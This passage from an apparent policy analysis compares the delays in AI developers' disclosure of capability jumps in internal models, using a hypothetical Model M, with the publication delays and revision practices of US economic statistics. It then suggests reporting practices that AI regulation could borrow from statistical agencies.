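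OpenAI made its announcement about its Critical cybersecurity threshold within a day of reaching its conclusion, so a company can report much faster than this. Unlike the Medicare breach, that announcement concerned a danger the company had just identified, not harm it had already done to a particular government.

### Employees and leaks

Employees may know about a jump before any evaluator does. Anthropic lets its staff report possible breaches of its safety policy, anonymously if they wish, and promises to protect them from retaliation. They can choose between at least two recipients, including an executive who does not work under the officer in charge of the policy. If the company confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, it must promptly tell its board and may tell the public.

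This channel is designed for reporting breaches, and a capability jump is not a breach. Suppose an engineer believes that Model M has crossed the threshold, but the chief executive has not determined that it has. The 30-day period for publishing an analysis has not started, so the company has not missed the deadline. The engineer could still argue that the assessment was careless, but that is harder to prove than a missed deadline.

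Anthropic also gives its final, unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, who can compare them with the public versions. It promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. These measures make it harder to mislead the public in a report, but confidentiality rules can still prevent an employee from describing an unreleased model to outsiders.

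Some employees talk to journalists anyway, as the sources for Axios's November report on unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI did. A leak can reach the public at any time, and the company can't redact it. But people tend to leak when they are alarmed or angry, which may be long after first internal use. An anonymous warning without test scores also gives a regulator little to act on, though a regulator with the power to demand answers can use it to decide which company to question.

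## How the delay compares with that of economic statistics

Central banks have long set interest rates, and states have long extended unemployment benefits, using figures for a month or quarter that has already ended. The publication delay is the time from the end of that period until the agency publishes the figure. For most of the main US series, this delay is short and the agencies announce publication dates in advance, which makes it a useful standard for judging how late the news of an internal AI model is.

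### How late the main US figures are

The monthly jobs report from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) describes employment in the week that includes the 12th of the month. According to BLS's *CES News Release Dates* (2026), the report normally comes out on the third Friday after that week ends, 20 days later.

Figures for gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, take a little longer. The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes three estimates for each quarter, roughly 30, 60 and 90 days after it ends. Figures for productivity, or output per hour of work, follow about a week after the first GDP estimate. On 5 November 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that productivity had grown at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026).

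The jobs report relies on a survey of employers. The records that nearly all employers must file for unemployment insurance provide a much fuller count. BLS's *Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages* describes a dataset of 12.2 million employer reports, which BLS first publishes about five months after each quarter ends.

| Series | Recent first figure | Publication delay | Average age of news | Later versions |
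|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly employment | November 2026, on 4 December | 20 days after the survey week | 35 days | Yearly correction against the fuller count |
| GDP | Third quarter of 2026, on 29 October | 29 days | 75 days | Two more within the quarter, then yearly and about five-yearly updates |
| Productivity | Third quarter of 2026, on 5 November | 36 days | 82 days | One about a month later |
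| Fuller payroll count | First quarter of 2026, on 28 August | 150 days | 196 days | Four more for first-quarter data, over the following year |

The average age of the information in a periodic report is P/2 + D, where P is the number of days between reports (30 for monthly surveys, 91 for quarterly reports) and D is the number of days a report takes to prepare. A quarterly AI report that took 30 days to prepare would be prompt by the standards of economic statistics, because its information would be 75 days old on average, the same as in the first GDP estimate.

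### Early estimates and their errors

Some of the data behind GDP, such as tax records, take months or years to arrive. BEA (2026) points out that if it waited for the most complete source, the Economic Census, it could publish GDP only every five years. Instead, it publishes an early estimate and revises it on a fixed schedule. Between 2000 and 2024, the first and third estimates of quarterly GDP growth differed by 0.52 percentage points on average. If the first estimate is 2 per cent, a third estimate of 1.5 or 2.5 per cent would not be unusual.

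BLS corrects the jobs survey once a year in a benchmark revision. BLS's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) lowered the number of jobs in March 2025 by 862,000, or 0.5 per cent. The average revision over the previous ten years, in either direction, was 0.2 per cent. BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* had earlier put the reduction at 911,000. The final figure came out in February 2026, more than ten months after the month it corrected. *The Preliminary Benchmark Revision Estimate* (Berger, 2026) explains that BLS spreads such a correction fairly smoothly over the preceding year, so job growth in that year was about 72,000 a month lower than first reported.

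The next revision looks much smaller, with a preliminary reduction of 79,000 jobs for March 2026, according to Baker (2026) in *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers*. Baker notes that large revisions usually come at economic turning points. The 2009 revision removed 902,000 jobs after the housing collapse, and the 2006 revision added 752,000 at the peak of the boom. One reason is that the survey misses jobs lost at firms that have closed and jobs gained at firms too new to be in the sample. The recent large revisions don't fit this pattern, and Baker tentatively attributes them to immigration.

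Tests of AI models have a similar weakness. A company designs the tests around the models it already has, so the tests are least reliable when a new model is very different from those, which is when a regulator most needs them.

### Why a recession takes so long to declare

A committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, dates the peaks and troughs of the US economy. A recession runs from a peak to the next trough. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcements* lists the date of each decision.

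| Turning point | Announcement | Days after the month ended |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, December 2007 | 1 December 2008 | 336 |
| Trough, June 2009 | 20 September 2010 | 447 |
| Peak, February 2020 | 8 June 2020 | 100 |
| Trough, April 2020 | 19 July 2021 | 445 |

When the NBER committee announced in June 2020 that a recession had begun, the recession was already over. The delay comes partly from how peaks and troughs are defined. According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, a significant decline must follow a peak, and after a trough activity must rise "for a sustained period". The committee can't confirm either condition until some time has passed.

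Monthly jobs figures kept coming out during these waits. The data were weeks old, but deciding what they meant took months or more than a year. AI thresholds based on the pace of progress, such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's, require the same kind of judgement. If a company has to report only after it concludes that it has crossed a threshold, outsiders must wait for that conclusion as well as the data. Requiring the company to report test scores on a set date avoids the wait for a conclusion, because it can send the scores before anyone agrees on what they mean.

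### What happened when the government shut down

The timetable for US economic statistics slipped when much of the government closed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 because Congress had not approved its funding. According to BLS's *Revised news release dates following the 2025 lapse in appropriations*, the September jobs report came out on 20 November, 48 days late. BLS moved the third-quarter productivity figure from 6 November to 8 January, 100 days after the quarter ended. Under a release-based rule, news of the invented Model M would come 98 days after its first internal use, about as long as the productivity figure took even with the shutdown.

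BEA cancelled its first estimate of third-quarter GDP and published a combined estimate on 23 December (BEA, 2025). It filled the gap in October's consumer prices by averaging the September and November figures where it had no others (BEA, 2026).

Household survey data for October 2025 were lost for good. BLS could collect that month's payroll figures from employers later, but it could not ask households afterward whether they had been working. BLS's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* confirms that there are no household estimates for the month, so the US has no official unemployment rate for it. A missed AI test can leave the same kind of gap, because a company can test saved copies of a model later but can't reconstruct how staff used the model if nobody kept records.

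Fortune (2025) noted that September's jobs numbers would be the last full measurement the Federal Reserve had before its December decision on interest rates. It also noted that President Trump had fired Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, after a disappointing jobs report for July. Government statisticians have no product to sell, but they can still come under pressure over unwelcome figures.

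### How late data delay an automatic decision

Extended benefits, which give unemployed people extra weeks of payments, show how late data affect an automatic rule. They start in a US state when a measure of unemployment there gets high enough. One measure is the insured unemployment rate, the share of workers covered by unemployment insurance who are claiming benefits. States may also use the total unemployment rate, according to PolicyRisk's *Labor Refines Weekly Jobless Claims Data Submission* (2025).

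Consider a simplified version, in which benefits start when a state's total unemployment rate, averaged over three months, reaches 6.5 per cent. The rate has been 5 per cent, but on 1 January it jumps to 8 per cent and stays there. The average is 6 per cent in January and 7 per cent in February:

(5 + 5 + 8) / 3 = 6, then (5 + 8 + 8) / 3 = 7

February is therefore the first month that meets the condition. BLS normally publishes state figures about three weeks after the month ends, so the benefits cannot start before about 21 March, 79 days after the jump, even though no official had to make a decision. Publication takes 21 of those days, and the other 58 pass because the rule averages several months to avoid reacting to a single bad figure.

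The government shutdown pushed the release of the September 2025 state figures from 21 October to 11 December, which would have delayed any decision based on them by 51 days.

The insured rate depends less on the household survey. States kept collecting benefit claims during the shutdown, and the Economic Policy Institute's *Amid the shutdown data blackout* describes these records as still useful and up to date. But states divide the number of claimants by an employment figure from the fuller payroll count, which is months old. If 60,000 people are claiming benefits in a state that had a million insured jobs in the latest count, the official rate is 6 per cent. If the state has since lost 50,000 of those jobs, the true rate is 6.3 per cent, and near a cut-off this difference could postpone the benefits that depend on it.

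An automatic rule for AI would have the same strengths and limits. If restrictions on Model M's use took effect as soon as the developer sent its quarterly summary on day 78, the regulator would not need another 30 days to decide, but the rule would not shorten the 78-day wait for the summary. Averaging over several models or months to avoid false alarms would delay the restrictions further.

### Why an internal model may not show up at all

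Even if BLS published its figures as soon as a quarter ended, they might show no effect from Model M. Before a technology affects national output, companies have to get access to it, learn to use it and change how they work. These steps take much longer than publication, and how long they take is much harder to predict.

If employers took a year after Model M's release on 20 April 2027 to get any measurable benefit from it, the first productivity figure to include that benefit would cover the second quarter of 2028. It would come out in early August, about 570 days after the model's first internal use. Publication delay would account for only 36 of those days. The rest would be the 98 days of internal use before release, the year of adoption and the wait for the quarter to end.

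While the model is internal, its effect on the national figures is tiny. Suppose it makes 1,000 researchers 1.5 times as productive, as if the company had hired 500 more. BLS counted about 148 million jobs in March 2022, so an average benchmark revision of 0.2 per cent would be about 295,000 jobs, nearly 600 times those 500 hires. The job count would not include the 500, because the company has not hired them. No customer is paying for the model's work yet either.

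It would also be impossible to tell from a strong productivity figure alone what had caused it. Newsroom America noted that the November release gave no detail on what had driven the 3.6 per cent growth. AI may have contributed, but a change in the mix of industries or ordinary fluctuation could produce the same figure.

### Model M and the economic calendar

Model M is first used internally on 12 January 2027, in the week that BLS surveys for the January jobs report. The table shows when that report and the other figures would appear if the agencies kept to their usual delays. The last two columns use the growth formula from the comparison of internal and public models, with ability doubling every 120 days.

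| Date in 2027 | What comes out | Day | Growth in ability since day 0 | Growth at twice the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Jobs report for January | 24 | 1.15 times | 1.3 times |
| 31 March | Developer's summaries to California and New York | 78 | 1.57 times | 2.5 times |
| 20 April | Model M and its public reports | 98 | 1.76 times | 3.1 times |
| About 30 April | First GDP estimate for the first quarter | 108 | 1.87 times | 3.5 times |
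| About 6 May | First productivity figure for the first quarter | 114 | 1.93 times | 3.7 times |
| Late August | Fuller payroll count for the first quarter | 228 | 3.7 times | 14 times |

For the week Model M went into use, the government would publish the number of jobs 54 days before any state had to receive a summary of the model's risks. The first productivity figure covering the model's internal use would come 36 days after the summaries were due and 16 days after the release. That would be six days before the developer could have a similarly large improvement ready.

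The dates alone make the two kinds of delay look more alike than they are. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year grows by only 0.9 per cent in 114 days, so a figure of that age still describes it fairly well. The AI measure grows by 93 per cent in the same time. For growth since the measurement to be no more than 0.9 per cent, an AI report would have to be less than two days old:

120 × log₂(1.009) ≈ 1.6 days

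A delay that is acceptable for GDP can be far too long for AI, because AI ability changes much faster. The comparison is imperfect, since economic output and AI ability are different quantities, and economies can also change suddenly, as they did in early 2020.

### Comparing the two kinds of delay

| | US economic statistics | AI disclosure at release |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 20 days for the jobs report to about 150 for the fuller payroll count | 42 to about 180 days in the few cases with published dates; no maximum |
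| Regularity | The agency announces dates in advance | The developer chooses the date, and may never release the model |
| Independence of publisher | A government agency with no product to sell, though politicians can press it | The company that built the model and profits from it |
| Revision | Fixed rounds, with the size of past corrections on record | No fixed rounds |
| Coverage | The whole economy, at first mostly from samples | Released models only |

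Economic statistics come out on a schedule and disclosures about new models don't, which may matter more than the difference in the length of the delay. An investor who knows that GDP will come out on 29 October can wait for it and will notice if it doesn't appear. Outsiders who have heard nothing about a new model can't tell whether the developer doesn't have one, is still testing one or has used one internally for months.

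People can draw conclusions about all employers from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' sample because the bureau chooses it for that purpose. But a company's released models are a poor sample of all its models, since the company decides which ones to release.

A statistical agency has to collect information from many thousands of employers before it can publish anything, while a developer already has its own test results. Most of the 20-day delay in a jobs report is spent collecting and processing data, but for much of the 98-day delay before Model M's release, the company may have known its results without disclosing them.

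### When a capability trigger is faster

For AI research automation, a capability trigger has a large advantage over economic statistics. If staff recognise Model M's ability on day 14 and the company publishes an analysis 30 days later, outsiders learn of it on day 44. The first productivity figure for that quarter comes 70 days later and probably doesn't reflect the model's work. If staff take 90 days to recognise the ability, the analysis comes out on day 120, after the productivity figure, but it would still be more useful because it would describe the model itself.

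The advantage over a fixed-date AI report is less secure. Suppose there is a probability q that the developer recognises the jump and reports it by day 14. Otherwise outsiders learn of it only at release, on day 98. The average delay is:

14q + 98(1 − q)

A quarterly report with 30 days of preparation has an average delay of 75 days. The trigger is therefore faster on average if q is above about 27 per cent, a modest requirement. If the developer keeps the model internal for a year, the 98-day delay becomes 365 days, and q has to be above about 83 per cent. If the developer never releases the model, outsiders may never find out unless recognition is certain.

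This comparison assumes that the quarterly report contains scores that would reveal the jump even if the company had not recognised it. BLS asks employers how many people are on their payroll whether or not anyone suspects a recession. A quarterly AI report has the same advantage only if it must include the same measurements every time. If the company instead has to say whether anything important has changed, the report depends as much as the trigger does on the company recognising the change.

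Economic statistics are a better guide than capability tests for some policies, such as payments to people who have lost work to AI. A test can show that a model could do an accountant's work, but only employment data can show whether accountants are losing their jobs. Payments triggered by the model's ability might start years too early or go to the wrong places.

### What AI reporting could borrow

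A regulator could set the same reporting dates for every developer, as BLS does for its own releases. The California and New York laws allow developers to send old assessments. A limit on the age of the information in each report would prevent this. Common dates would also reduce the risk of leaks about product launches, because a report that comes out every quarter reveals little about when a company plans to release a model.

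Early estimates could help with the rushed work that Greenblatt and others worry about. A developer could send its main test scores, marked as preliminary, within two weeks of first internal use, and a fuller analysis 60 days later. Anthropic's staff at first gave Claude Mythos Preview too much credit for research. With an official first estimate, the company could have reported the possible jump early and then corrected it openly.

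Corrections are more useful when readers know how large they usually are. BEA can tell people to expect a change of about half a percentage point in GDP growth because it has kept its old estimates and compared them with the revised ones. AI developers could do the same with their estimates of how much AI speeds up their research. After a few years, a regulator would know whether a company's first figures tended to be too low.

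Embedded evaluators could carry out a version of the yearly benchmark revision. Each quarter the developer would report quick measures, such as staff estimates and scores on a few tests. Once a year the evaluators would compare these with fuller records of what the company's models had done and publish the difference. BLS's payroll records are also checked when a person claims unemployment benefits. The state confirms that the employer exists and has been paying into the fund, so an employer that leaves workers out of its records risks discovery. AI reporting has no such check, but the logs of a company's computing power could provide a similar one for its reports about internal models, if auditors could see them.

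Outsiders can also estimate a figure before its official publication. InsuranceNewsNet's *Latest Third-Quarter GDP Growth Estimate 4.6 Percent Wed, 26 Aug 2026* (2026) reproduces an Atlanta Federal Reserve notice about GDPNow, a model that estimates GDP growth ahead of BEA's first figure. Researchers could similarly estimate how capable the best internal AI models are, using public models, chip purchases and published research. GDPNow's forecasters find out within weeks how wrong they were, but AI forecasters could learn from their mistakes in this way only if developers published regular scores.

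BLS's confidentiality protections are harder to copy because only a few companies build frontier models. BLS protects individual employers by combining their data with those of many others and withholding figures that could identify one of them. If a regulator published the total computing power that two companies used for AI research, each could subtract its own share and learn the other's. With three companies, each would still learn the combined figure for its two competitors. A regulator might therefore have to publish broad ranges, or wait a few months before releasing exact numbers, while still receiving the full figures on the fixed date.
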